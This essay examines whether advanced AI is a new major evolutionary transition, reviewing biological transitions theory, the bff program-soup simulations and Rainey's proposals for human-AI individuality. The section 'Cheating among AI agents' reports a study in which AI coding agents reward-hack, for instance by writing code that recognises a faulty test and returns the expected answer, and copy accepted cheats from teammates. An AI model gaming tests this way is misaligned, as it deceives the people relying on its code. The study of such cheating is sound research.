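# Advanced AI as a New Major Evolutionary Transition

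## What a major evolutionary transition is

A major evolutionary transition is a rare change in the history of life in which separate entities form a larger unit, or in which living things begin to store and pass on information in a new way. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry unified these events in one theory in 1995, in the book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and a shorter review in *Nature*. They wanted to explain why some lineages have grown so much more complex over roughly 3.5 billion years, while bacteria and other simple cells still predominate. Several authors now argue that artificial intelligence is the next transition, or could become it, and Szathmáry warned in 2026 about AI that evolves. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as a transition, which biologists have disputed for most of the time since 1995.

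The 1995 list has eight entries:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules inside compartments, the forerunners of cells |
| 2 | Independent genes | Chromosomes, which tie genes together |
| 3 | RNA serving as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene and protein as enzyme, with a genetic code between them |
| 4 | Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (larger cells with a nucleus and mitochondria) |
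| 5 | Asexual clones | Sexual populations |
| 6 | Protists (single-celled eukaryotes) | Animals, plants and fungi |
| 7 | Solitary animals | Colonies with castes that do not breed |
| 8 | Primate societies | Human societies with language |

Three features recur across major transitions. First, parts that could once replicate alone can afterwards replicate only within a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer reproduce outside a cell. Second, the parts divide labour, as queens and workers do in a honeybee colony. Third, new ways of storing and transmitting information appear. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same DNA, for instance, yet liver cells give rise to liver cells because dividing cells also pass on the chemical settings that switch genes on and off. A transition need not have all of these features,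 and Szathmáry (2015) points out in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* that nobody ever claimed otherwise.

### Why cooperation is the central problem

Natural selection operates in any population whose members vary, pass their variations on to offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of those variations. A member of such a population is an evolutionary individual. Genes, cells and colonies can be evolutionary individuals, as well as whole organisms. Sometimes several of these levels qualify at once, and then selection at one level may work against selection at another.

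*Steps to individuality in biology and culture* (Davison and Michod, 2023) illustrates the conflict between a group and its parts using the relatives of *Volvox*, green algae that live as swimming colonies of cells. A colony swims because its cells beat their whip-like flagella together. But a cell cannot divide, or cannot divide as fast, while it has flagella. A mutant cell that keeps dividing instead of helping the colony swim will therefore multiply inside the colony and harm it. Biologists call such a mutant a cheat. Cancer is the same phenomenon in an animal's body. Selection among the parts favours cheats in every group of this kind, so each transition needed something to hold them back.

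One restraint is relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that selection favours a costly act of help when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through recent common descent. Suppose that helping costs an animal two offspring and allows its full sister to raise five more. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so rb is 2.5, which is more than 2, and genes for helping spread. If the recipient is only a half-sister, r is 1/4, rb falls to 1.25, and the same genes die out.

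Hamilton's rule explains why animals help each other. A major transition also requires conflict within the group to become negligible, according to West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They compare a young animal's relatedness (r) to its siblings with its relatedness to its own offspring. The animal can either stay and help its mother or leave and breed. If the mother mates with one male for life, r is 1/2 in both cases, so selection favours whichever course produces more young, which is also the best course for the group. If she mates with many males, the siblings are half-siblings, and r to them is only 1/4. If a helper could then raise three half-siblings by giving up two offspring of its own, the group would gain one animal. But selection would favour leaving, because three half-siblings count for 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and two offspring count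 for 2 × 1/2 = 1. A larger benefit could make selection favour helping in this case, but the interests of the helper and the group would still diverge.

The historical record fits this argument well. Colonies with permanent non-breeding castes have evolved only in lineages where offspring stayed to help parents that were asexual or monogamous for life. Promiscuous birds and mammals often cooperate in raising young, but none of them has evolved such castes.

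For bodies, the equivalent of monogamy is a single-cell stage. An animal that grows from one fertilised egg consists of near-identical cells, so selection has little variation among them to act on, and the eggs or sperm pass on the genes of a skin cell that leaves no descendants of its own. West and colleagues note that permanent multicellularity has arisen only where daughter cells stay together after division. Cellular slime moulds instead form bodies by gathering cells from their surroundings. They have remained multicellular for only part of their life cycle, with enough internal conflict to sustain cheats.

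Policing is a third restraint. In bees, ants and wasps, males hatch from unfertilised eggs, so even in a monogamous family a worker is more closely related to its own sons (1/2) than to its brothers (1/4) and stands to gain by laying eggs. Honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs so efficiently that a worker gains almost nothing by laying them. However, West and colleagues think policing played a small part in most transitions within a species.

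Partners from different species are not kin, so their cooperation depends largely on being passed to offspring together. A mitochondrion reaches the next generation only inside its host's egg, so it can multiply only by helping the host reproduce. Partners that are passed on separately can cheat more easily, and their hosts often reward cooperation and penalize cheating. Legumes, for example, send more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more.

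### Like and unlike partners

In 1997 the biologist David Queller named two kinds of transition, fraternal and egalitarian. A fraternal transition unites similar, related entities, as when cells formed multicellular organisms. The early advantage comes mostly from scale, and specialisation develops later. An egalitarian transition unites unlike partners, as when two microbes formed the eukaryotic cell, and each partner brings a different ability from the start. Kinship limits conflict in fraternal transitions, but Szathmáry argues that egalitarian ones must rely on fairness in reproduction. Most of a body's cells can go without leaving descendants because its germ cells carry the same genes. In a lichen, which is a partnership of a fungus and an alga, both partners must keep reproducing because fungal cells never give rise to algal ones. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in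 individuality between humans and AI*, considers whether humans and AI might join in a comparable way.

A model that Szathmáry helped to develop in the 1980s shows how selection can sustain a union of unlike partners. It describes primitive cells, little more than droplets, that need two kinds of gene to grow. One kind copies itself faster and tends to crowd out the other within a droplet. When a droplet divides, its two daughters get different mixes of genes by chance. Daughters with a good balance grow and divide sooner, so selection among droplets keeps restoring the mixture that selection within them destroys. This works because each droplet holds few genes, has a single parent and takes in no genes from other droplets. Without those conditions, the faster-copying gene may take over. Much of the later argument about whether a new kind of group could become an individual depends on whether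 the group meets similar conditions.

### Two criteria

The original list mixed two kinds of event. Queller remarked that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had in effect written two books in one, the first about inheritance and the second about cooperation. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report that the main criticism of the list has been that it lacks theoretical unity.

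Under the information criterion, a change is a major transition if it brings a new way of storing and transmitting information. Under the stricter individuality criterion, it must also produce a new unit that reproduces and that selection acts on as a whole. The origin of the eukaryotic cell meets both criteria. The genetic code is harder to classify because it transformed inheritance, but biologists disagree about whether it also united formerly independent things.

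Szathmáry's 2015 revision kept both tests and defended the combination as "a feature rather than a bug". The new list has seven entries. It combines the origin of chromosomes with that of the first cells, and counts the origin of plastids, the photosynthetic bodies inside plant and algal cells, as a separate transition. It no longer counts sex as a major transition. Two mating animals share the benefits of reproduction, but the pair does not become part of anything larger, and it does not produce new pairs the way a cell produces new cells. Szathmáry also adopted a division of each transition into phases, in which a higher-level unit forms, maintains itself, and then evolves further.

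In the same year, West and colleagues instead narrowed the subject to new individuals, which excluded the genetic code, sex and language. They required that members be unable to replicate outside the group, and that conflict within the group be so slight that one can treat it as a single organism pursuing its own reproduction. Leaf-cutter ants, honeybees and the higher termites meet both conditions, while human societies meet neither. Social aphids have little conflict but can still breed without their soldiers, so they fail the first. *Melipona* bees depend on one another completely, but they fail the second because between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete wastefully to become queens.

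The narrower reading has gained ground. It makes the theory easier to test because it applies the same question about cheats to every case. That does not make the broader reading wrong, and Szathmáry has not given it up. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), an introduction he co-wrote, still treats the origin of new individuals and the origin of new inheritance systems as two processes under one name that often but not always coincide.

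### The dispute over human societies

Language, the eighth entry, is the clearest example of a transition that meets one criterion but not obviously another. It easily meets the information criterion, because speakers can combine words into an effectively unlimited number of messages and pass them on to people who are not their children, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations. It also lets people negotiate who does what, which ants cannot do. But a beehive sends out swarms that found new hives, and it is hard to say what the corresponding event would be for a society. Szathmáry concedes that human groups are too transitory to make a transition in the purely biological sense, and bases the case on culture instead, arguing that groups with more successful customs flourish and their neighbours copy them.

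The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea doubts that this is enough. In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023), he compares human societies with the established cases and finds that they differ in four ways.

The first concerns boundaries. Selection needs a distinct thing to act on, but people belong to many groups that cut across each other. Families span villages and trade associations span nations, whereas cells are divided much more neatly among organs.

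McShea's second reason, the most damaging of the four, concerns reproduction. An entity can succeed under selection by lasting longer, growing, or leaving more offspring. Only the last is known for building complex adaptations, because each generation contains many variants that are tested side by side. Societies occasionally split or plant colonies, but McShea thinks most just spread or persist without leaving daughter societies.

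The remaining two concern how a transition changes the parts. Parts of a true higher individual specialize permanently. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, whereas a fireman may become a pianist, and almost any random handful of people would include some who could found a new population. Parts also tend to lose genes and structures they no longer need. Mitochondria have lost many of their genes, and animal cells have fewer internal structures than free-living protists. Human bodies show no comparable loss, and a person can survive alone in the wild.

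McShea presents all this as grounds for doubting that a transition has happened, but does not deny that one has. McShea describes the judgements as largely impressionistic, and they do not rule out that societies have become individuals by some quite different route.

*Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) is the strongest reply in the same journal issue, mainly because it includes numbers. Carmel traced the largest political unit in existence at successive dates over the past 12,000 years and found that its population rose about ten-million-fold, from hundreds to more than a billion. Foragers had two to four occupations, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, ancient Egypt had over 60, and a current US government list has 5,412. Carmel argues that since those first cities, hardly any small group has had the skills to live in complete isolation. People can change jobs, but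 they are still far more specialised than members of a band in which everyone does nearly everything. Human societies lack sterile castes, which Carmel regards as a requirement of genetic inheritance. A society that evolves through culture can reorganise itself when its members change their behaviour, without anyone giving up reproduction.

This is a fair answer on the division of labour but a much weaker one on reproduction. A series that follows the largest polity from one date to the next records growth, a kind of success that McShea considers too weak to build an individual. Carmel adds that some societies die out or join stronger ones, but those are also cases of persistence and growth. Carmel also grants that the differences from biology cast doubt on the label and calls the supposed transition embryonic.

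Davison and Michod respond to the difficulty by proposing a different candidate for the new individual, an integrated group of traditions, such as the toolmaking, hunting and butchery that early humans practised and taught together. People copy traditions, so it makes some sense to speak of the traditions' reproductive success. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, objects that a tradition is more like a trait than an organism, because it is something individuals or groups have. Nejad Kourki agrees with McShea's second reason and treats it as decisive, since a unit that does not reproduce cannot accumulate adaptations in the way the theory requires. Mutual dependence does not solve this problem, since the citizens of a modern state may be unable to live apart even if the state has no offspring. Nejad Kourki concludes that the broader framework of 1995 may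 still help to explain human history, but that the theory of new individuals does not apply to it.

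## The view that AI is already a new transition in information and cooperation

Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that AI is already a major transition. He makes the case in "Evolutionary Transition," the tenth chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which Antikythera publishes online. He argues that living things gain an advantage by predicting what will happen around them, and that they often predict better after joining together. He considers AI the latest instance of this because people and machines form more powerful predictors in partnership.

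Agüera y Arcas extends the 1995 list of transitions through human history to AI. Farming made people, animals and plants depend on one another. Cities added machines and divided human labour much further. The Industrial Revolution joined people to heat engines, and he compares the energy this released to the energy mitochondria gave the cell. Electrification then let distant parts of whole continents act in step, roughly as the first nervous systems did for animals. Until the 2020s, machines handled only simple, local control, as in a dam or a car, and human brains did all the complex modelling. He expects complex artificial predictors to outnumber people soon. Here he writes that AI "may represent yet a further major transition", although elsewhere in the chapter he states this as fact.

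In the 1970s the Soviet-American cyberneticist Valentin Turchin described an older form of this idea, the "metasystem transition", in which systems combine into a larger one that models its surroundings better and so survives better. Agüera y Arcas follows Turchin in arguing that transitions seem to come faster and faster because better predictors are also better learners, and better learners reach the next transition sooner.

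### The bff simulation

Much of his confidence comes from a computer simulation called bff, which *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes. It starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, such as "move a pointer" or "copy a byte", and almost all the others do nothing. In each round the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps, and splits it back into two programs. Because the instructions act on the same string that contains them, the programs can rewrite themselves and each other. The researchers don't set a goal for the programs or score them.

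In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copy themselves over their partners took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Replicators present by chance at the start do not explain this, since takeovers occurred within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When the team added a hand-written replicator to the soup, it took over in 22 per cent of runs of that length. Takeovers were about as common with random mutation switched off. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. The result depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, where the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, no replicators appeared in billions of executions.

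Agüera y Arcas says that the mergers in bff have all three features of a major transition. On this reading, pieces of code that once copied themselves separately join into longer programs that copy only as a whole. A follow-up he co-wrote, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), makes this reading harder to defend. It introduces a detector that catches the first replicator when it appears rather than after it has taken over. Ordinary bff went through about 5 million programs before producing a replicator. Generating programs at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions.

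That comparison makes random search look somewhat better than it is, because someone had to choose the favourable mix of bytes. When the team mutated one byte in a hundred without any such tuning, the search took 440 million programs. In a second experiment, Knierim and colleagues blocked the program from joining pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, though they no longer took over the soup. Merging therefore seems to matter much more for the spread of replicators than for their origin. The simulation is still good evidence that self-copying can emerge without anyone aiming at it, but it is weak evidence that merging drives the growth of complexity. Its programs are also very different from people and their machines.

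### Digital and genetic information

An earlier version of the argument relied on the amount of digital information. In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), written before today's language models existed, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp argued that a transition merging technology, biology and society was already under way. The digital share of the world's stored information had risen from less than 1 per cent in the mid-1980s to more than 99 per cent thirty years later. Digital copies are almost perfect, and some multiply more than others, as when users repost one message thousands of times and ignore the next. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp suggested that digital and biological information might either compete under natural selection or fuse into a superorganism with little internal conflict.

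Gillings and colleagues estimated that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes digitally in 2014, some 500 times what it would take to store every living person's genome. The DNA in all the cells on Earth held about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. They wrote in their abstract that digital information had reached "a similar magnitude" to information in the biosphere, but by these figures the biosphere held more than 10¹⁵ times as much. They expected digital storage to catch up in about 110 years, assuming growth of 38 per cent a year, the top of their range. At 30 per cent, it would take about 135 years. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) estimates that information flows among living things at roughly 10²⁴ bits per second, perhaps a billion times the rate through technology.

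These totals matter little here because the information criterion concerns how new a method is, not how much it stores. Writing, for example, was already new when only a few scribes could do it. Digital copying easily meets this criterion, but it arrived with computers, decades before the systems that Agüera y Arcas has in mind, which makes it harder to credit AI with the change. AI adds software that acts on information without a person having to read it first, which Gillings and colleagues compare to the way an organism expresses its genes. If computing and AI count as one long change, there is a good case that it meets the information criterion.

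### Dependence without offspring

The individuality criterion is much harder to meet. Agüera y Arcas's best answer is that modern people could no longer live without their machines. He contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle without tools and come out three days later with baskets of food. He says city dwellers are now so specialised that, like a cell taken from your body, they could not survive alone.

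He then imagines a nuclear weapon exploding high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that destroys most electronics. Nothing would change for the Pirahã. The United States of 1924 would have coped, since only half of its households had electricity and its critical infrastructure was largely mechanical. Today the water pumps, refineries, farms and trucks would stop, and mass death would follow quickly.

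This argument is a serious answer to the half of the objection that concerns mutual dependence. A large city could hardly raise its next generation with the power permanently off, and the machines depend on people at least as heavily. But the whole must also replicate, and the argument does not show that it does. New York and its electronics do not produce daughter cities that inherit their traits and compete with one another. Nejad Kourki made the same point about states, and Rainey's proposal for uniting humans and AI depends on arranging the joint reproduction that is missing here.

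The dependence is also largely a matter of skill. A New Yorker's baby raised among the Pirahã would presumably learn to live as they do, but a mitochondrion could not learn to live by itself. The thought experiment also concerns electronics in general, since the pumps and trucks would fail even if nobody had ever built a language model. The argument therefore better supports a transition to electronic civilisation than one to AI.

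Counting farming, cities and industry as major transitions makes it easier for AI to qualify, but it also makes the label less meaningful. Agüera y Arcas adds at least four transitions from roughly the last ten thousand years to the 1995 list of eight, which spans billions of years. None of his additions created a unit that reproduces as a whole. If growing interdependence is enough, banking and container shipping seem to belong on the list too. He attributes the acceleration of transitions to learning, but some of it probably comes from applying this looser test to recent history, where many more cases meet it.

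### The transitions in cooperative AI research

Even if AI is not a transition, the earlier ones might teach researchers how to make AI systems cooperate. Cooperative AI is a field that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's founding agenda. It mentions biologists' view of life's history as the formation of ever larger cooperative structures, to show that cooperation is a fundamental scientific problem. It later suggests that competition between groups drove the transitions, and cites them as evidence that better cooperation tends to benefit everyone. But its research programme is organised around four capabilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) and depends little on the idea of major transitions.

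Two of the same authors, Kevin McKee and Joel Leibo, later co-wrote *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), in which the transitions are a central theme but serve a different purpose. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues worry that AI will run out of new data to learn from, and they propose that interacting agents could generate it, as competing and cooperating organisms have done. In their account, a higher-level unit controls its members by shaping what they experience.

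The closest connection is a recent paper, *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), with Agüera y Arcas again a co-author. It describes a soup much like bff, except that each program has a budget of energy. Each instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy tends to run faster. One instruction steals energy from the partner, but some is lost in the transfer, so a program that takes 10 units keeps only 8. Stealing always benefits the program that does it in the short run, yet it stayed rare even when programs met at random and had no memory of past encounters. Two programs that steal from each other drain the energy they both need to copy themselves, so they often fail to reproduce.

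This shows that cheating can sometimes limit itself without kinship or policing, but only under rather special conditions. In a simplified version of the model, thieves took over whenever the energy gained in an encounter decided who reproduced next. When the researchers distributed energy very unequally, randomly mixed populations became simple programs with little energy, and complex replicators evolved only where programs met just their neighbours, which were often copies of themselves. Jha and colleagues also use a weak definition of cooperation. They call a program cooperative if it does not steal, even though it still reproduces by overwriting its partner.

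Interest in the framework is still growing. On 17 and 18 September 2026 the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, held a working group on "symbiogenesis", the merging of organisms into new forms of life, as a way of thinking about humans and AI. Agüera y Arcas organised it with James Evans of the University of Chicago (a co-author of the bff paper), Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego, and Alice Guan of Google. Google paid for part of the meeting. According to the institute's account, *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, the biologists, philosophers and computer scientists who attended plan to write a position paper, and some are seeking money for research on combined human and AI systems. Evans expects the idea to be useful for AI safety and regulation. The group has not yet published any findings.

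### Cheating among AI agents

One can argue from this work that groups of AI agents will need restraints on cheating. Past transitions succeeded only where something restrained cheating. People now set AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to work in large groups, where an agent may also do better by breaking the rules.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether cheating spreads among such agents. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

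Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, whereas policing among honeybees destroys the eggs and leaves nothing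 to copy. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the record showed one cheater and no verdicts, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

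The results support the general worry about cheats, but they also show a limit of the biological comparison. A cheating cell spreads by leaving more descendants, while these agents left none and imitated what they saw. Relatedness, which limits conflict among a body's cells, therefore need not help here. In Vaid's main experiments, the agents in a team were all copies of one model, about as closely related as possible, and cheating still spread almost unchecked. Copies that gain nothing from each other's success have no reason to hold back for each other's sake, and they all share the same weaknesses.

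Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its training may explain this, in which case developers could prevent a good deal of cheating by changing individual agents, without any policing by the group. Vaid cautions that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI. The study is also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

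### Costs to members and outsiders

Even if researchers found restraints as effective as those in a body, they might not want all the side effects. McShea noted that the parts of a new individual tend to become simpler, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that social insects with specialised castes have smaller brains. Clever parts may be more useful, but simple ones are easier to control, and suppressing cheats takes resources. Simpler parts may be an acceptable trade-off, or even a welcome change, in a team of software agents. They are much less attractive if some of the parts are people, and they would also defeat the purpose of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, because simplified parts produce fewer new ideas.

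The other problem is that a group can cooperate well at the expense of outsiders. The cheats in Vaid's experiments did their teammates no obvious harm, since they gave them a method that worked, but they would have harmed whoever relied on the code. Dafoe and colleagues discuss this kind of harm at some length. Companies can collude on prices, pricing algorithms may learn to do so without communicating, and criminals also benefit from better ways to trust one another.

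They reply that large, widely shared improvements in cooperation should still do more good than harm, because the benefits to those who cooperate add up while gains in the power to coerce tend to cancel out. As evidence, they cite the major transitions, in which larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. But they also say that competition between groups plausibly drove those transitions, and some groups lose when groups compete. A group may prevail partly because it exploits outsiders well, so its success is poor evidence that the outsiders were better off.

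## The view that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, accepts the stricter individuality criterion and asks what humans and AI would need to meet it together. In his 2023 paper *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he called such a transition "imminently realizable". Carmel and colleagues, in their introduction to the same journal issue, placed the paper in a line of enquiry they considered more speculative than the rest. By 2026 Rainey also called his analysis of humans and AI speculative, though he had become clearer about which arrangements would count.

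Rainey does not expect people to merge with one another. A government could in principle make groups reproduce, in a loose sense, by assigning everyone to a group, forbidding them to leave it or have children outside it, and letting only successful groups split in two. But the state would have to enforce these rules forever, because members would gain by breaking the ones that disadvantaged them. Rainey thinks an egalitarian transition between people and AI would be far easier, because AI is software that anyone can copy.

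### How a scaffold works

Natural selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce, since it only begins once they do. Rainey's solution is a scaffold, an outside condition that makes groups vary, reproduce and inherit traits before they can do so by themselves. In his example, microbes have used up most of the oxygen in a pond. Oxygen is still plentiful at the surface, but cells need something to cling to there, and reeds provide it. A single cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat around the stem. Eventually the mat grows too heavy and collapses, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed.

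The cells have no inborn capacity for group life, yet the mats now meet the conditions for selection. Gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ. When a cell from one mat reaches an empty reed, it can found a new mat, which is in effect an offspring and resembles its parent because it grew from a single cell. Cells that divide fast but build a short-lived mat do well for a while and then die with it. Making glue for the mat slows a cell's growth, but cells that make it may found more mats in the long run. Rainey expects mats to evolve their own life cycle, with some cells specialised for dispersal, until they no longer need the reeds. Microbes in laboratory experiments have evolved life cycles of this kind.

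Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tried the same principle on communities of two kinds of cell. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, identical except for the fluorescent protein each made, so that a balanced community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities and discarded the rest. Each chosen community left two offspring, each started by moving about 100 of its cells into a fresh well. In one version they chose the 30 at random, and after 35 cycles green had taken over every community, because green cells grow slightly faster. In the other they chose the 30 closest to yellow, and the mixture persisted.

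The experiment shows that selection on groups can hold back selection within them, as in the droplet model from the 1980s, even when the partners have no established way of working together. But the experimenters supplied the scaffold in every cycle. Rainey predicts that communities under continued selection would evolve ways to keep their own balance. A mathematical model he helped develop supports this prediction, but the experiment did not demonstrate it.

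The experiments also cannot show that people and AI would respond in the same way. Rogers and McConnell knew which trait they wanted and eliminated half the population every two days to get it. Their 35 cycles took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take close to 900 years.

### Inheriting an AI

A person and an AI assistant already affect each other, but the pair has no offspring. Rainey's remedy is a law that would require everyone to have an AI device and parents to have its contents copied to a new device for each child. The child would then inherit both the parents' genes and software shaped by the parents' lives. Parents already do something similar when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions. Rainey expects selection on these pairs to deepen each partner's dependence on the other until the law becomes unnecessary.

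He suggests that copying from one parent would work best, because mitochondria inherited from both parents would probably conflict and harm the offspring. He worries most that a state, a political movement or a religious group could interfere with what passes to children and so steer their behaviour.

The copying rule matters because it determines whether human–AI composites differ heritably, and so whether selection can act on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 mothers from 100 families each pass their own AI to their children. Twenty of the AIs lead their users to raise three children each, and the other 80 lead theirs to raise two. The next generation has 60 + 160 = 220 children, and 60 of them, or 27 per cent, have the first kind of AI, up from 20 per cent. If the difference lasts, most children will have the first kind after four generations, or about a century.

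Now suppose one company gives all 100 families the same model and updates it for everyone at once. Some families still have more children than others, but the AI adds no heritable difference between them because it is part of their shared environment, like the climate.

Today's assistants are closer to the single-supplier case, since many people use the same few models and developers replace them often. A parent could still pass on the personal layer, such as stored conversations and settings. But this would make human-AI composites differ from one another only if the layer survived every change of model and the children kept it, and many children would probably rather start afresh.

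One objection is that people also hand down hammers, which have changed along with the people who make and use them. Rainey accepts much of this, and allows that one could scaffold a union of humans and hammers too. He replies that AI learns from its user and responds at once, which a hammer can hardly do, so mutual dependence could develop much faster. In 2026 he added that dams and tools may outlast their makers but usually remain part of the environment, whereas an AI inherited under his rule would belong to the system that links parents and offspring.

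The first reply is a good reason to expect AI to matter more than hammers, but it is about speed. The second depends entirely on the rule, and a law requiring every family to hand down a hammer would satisfy it equally well. Language is an even harder case. Children reliably acquire it from the people who raise them, and it shapes how they think, yet Rainey counts it among the inventions that have not created a new individual. Unless he adds a condition, such as that neither partner can reproduce without the other, his category will include much of ordinary culture.

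### From one global AI to three routes

Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, described a very different arrangement in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion article in *PNAS*. They imagined an AI that spreads through the world's institutions without replicating. It would coordinate information and decisions, while people supplied energy, bodies and reproduction. They compared this to the eukaryotic cell but called the analogy imperfect, because AI comes from human culture and had no independent ancestors. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists as early signs AI's influence on whom people choose as partners, their careers and their access to education, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

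Selection needs a population, but a single AI that united all of humanity would have no rivals or offspring. Bownds (2025), discussing the article on a science blog, interprets it as suggesting competition between cultures that have each absorbed AI in their own way. Those cultures would be rivals, but McShea's objection to societies in general would still apply, because a culture that displaces its neighbour has grown without reproducing.

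Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, largely concedes the point. He uses "autogenic" to mean that a lineage produces the new component from within itself. Most such components, like duplicated genes, remain part of the existing individual, but a few escape. For example, some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish pass from animal to animal and evolve as separate lineages. A transition would require the component to take part in the reproduction of the lineage that made it. Something like this has happened in the laboratory, where mutant cells that exploited simple groups came to serve as the groups' reproductive cells.

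Rainey then sets out three routes for AI. In the first, AI persists and improves without reproducing, as developers retrain it and carry its improvements forward. He says that current language models broadly fit this description. Such AI could change which people thrive, and might even act as a scaffold if institutions allowed people to have children only when paired with a particular system. But the combination of human and AI would still leave no offspring, so by Rainey's test today's chatbots and their users are not an evolutionary individual.

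The second route begins with AI lineages that replicate and evolve by themselves, and then form partnerships with humans. These partnerships would resemble the alliances between microbes that produced complex cells, and would also need to police conflict. Rainey (2023) had already raised this possibility in a separate Viewpoint article. In the third route, children inherit AI through their upbringing, as under the copying rule. He considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

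The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict any of this. It also announces a workshop on the subject in Plön in November 2026, but no results from the workshop have been published yet.

### Whether a partnership would hold

Rainey expects selection on a partnership to align the partners' interests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites his article with Hochberg and examines a related question with a mathematical model. In the model, many AI generations pass during each human one. Some copies in an AI lineage help people and replicate less as a result, while the others only copy themselves. Occasionally a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and people mainly repair the copies that have helped them, so helping works as a kind of insurance against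 these failures.

The insurance has limits. In the simplest case, the share of copies that help settles at

p/c

where p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation and c is the fraction of its offspring that a copy gives up by helping. If p is 0.02 and c is 0.1, selection favours a lineage in which only a fifth of the copies help. This assumes that the AI cannot repair itself and that people never repair the wrong copies. Mistakes by people lower the share further, and so does any ability of the AI to recover alone.

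AI's dependence on people gives people some protection. In the model, if AI cannot repair itself, its numbers collapse as the human population shrinks, and people do not die out. If AI can repair itself, the result may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures. In 52 per cent of them, the share of helpful AI rose within ten human generations to the level that the human population needed to keep growing.

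The numbers are illustrative, and the model describes two populations that affect each other but includes no composites that reproduce as one. It still makes Rainey's expectation look optimistic, because mutual dependence does not reliably align the partners and may not last. *Cognition spaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing human-AI coevolution with earlier transitions. It suggests that human-AI pairs could become a unit of selection, but that coevolution may produce only harmful dependence unless something aligns incentives and suppresses conflict.

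### Slow families and fast companies

Human generations are also slow compared with software. If a developer replaced its model twice a year, it would release about 50 versions in the 25 years between a child's birth and the birth of that child's own children. Selection on the red and green communities worked because it acted every two days, before the green cells could take over, whereas selection on families would act only once a generation. In the meantime, developers and users would choose among versions for reasons such as price and convenience, and whatever had helped one family raise more children could easily disappear.

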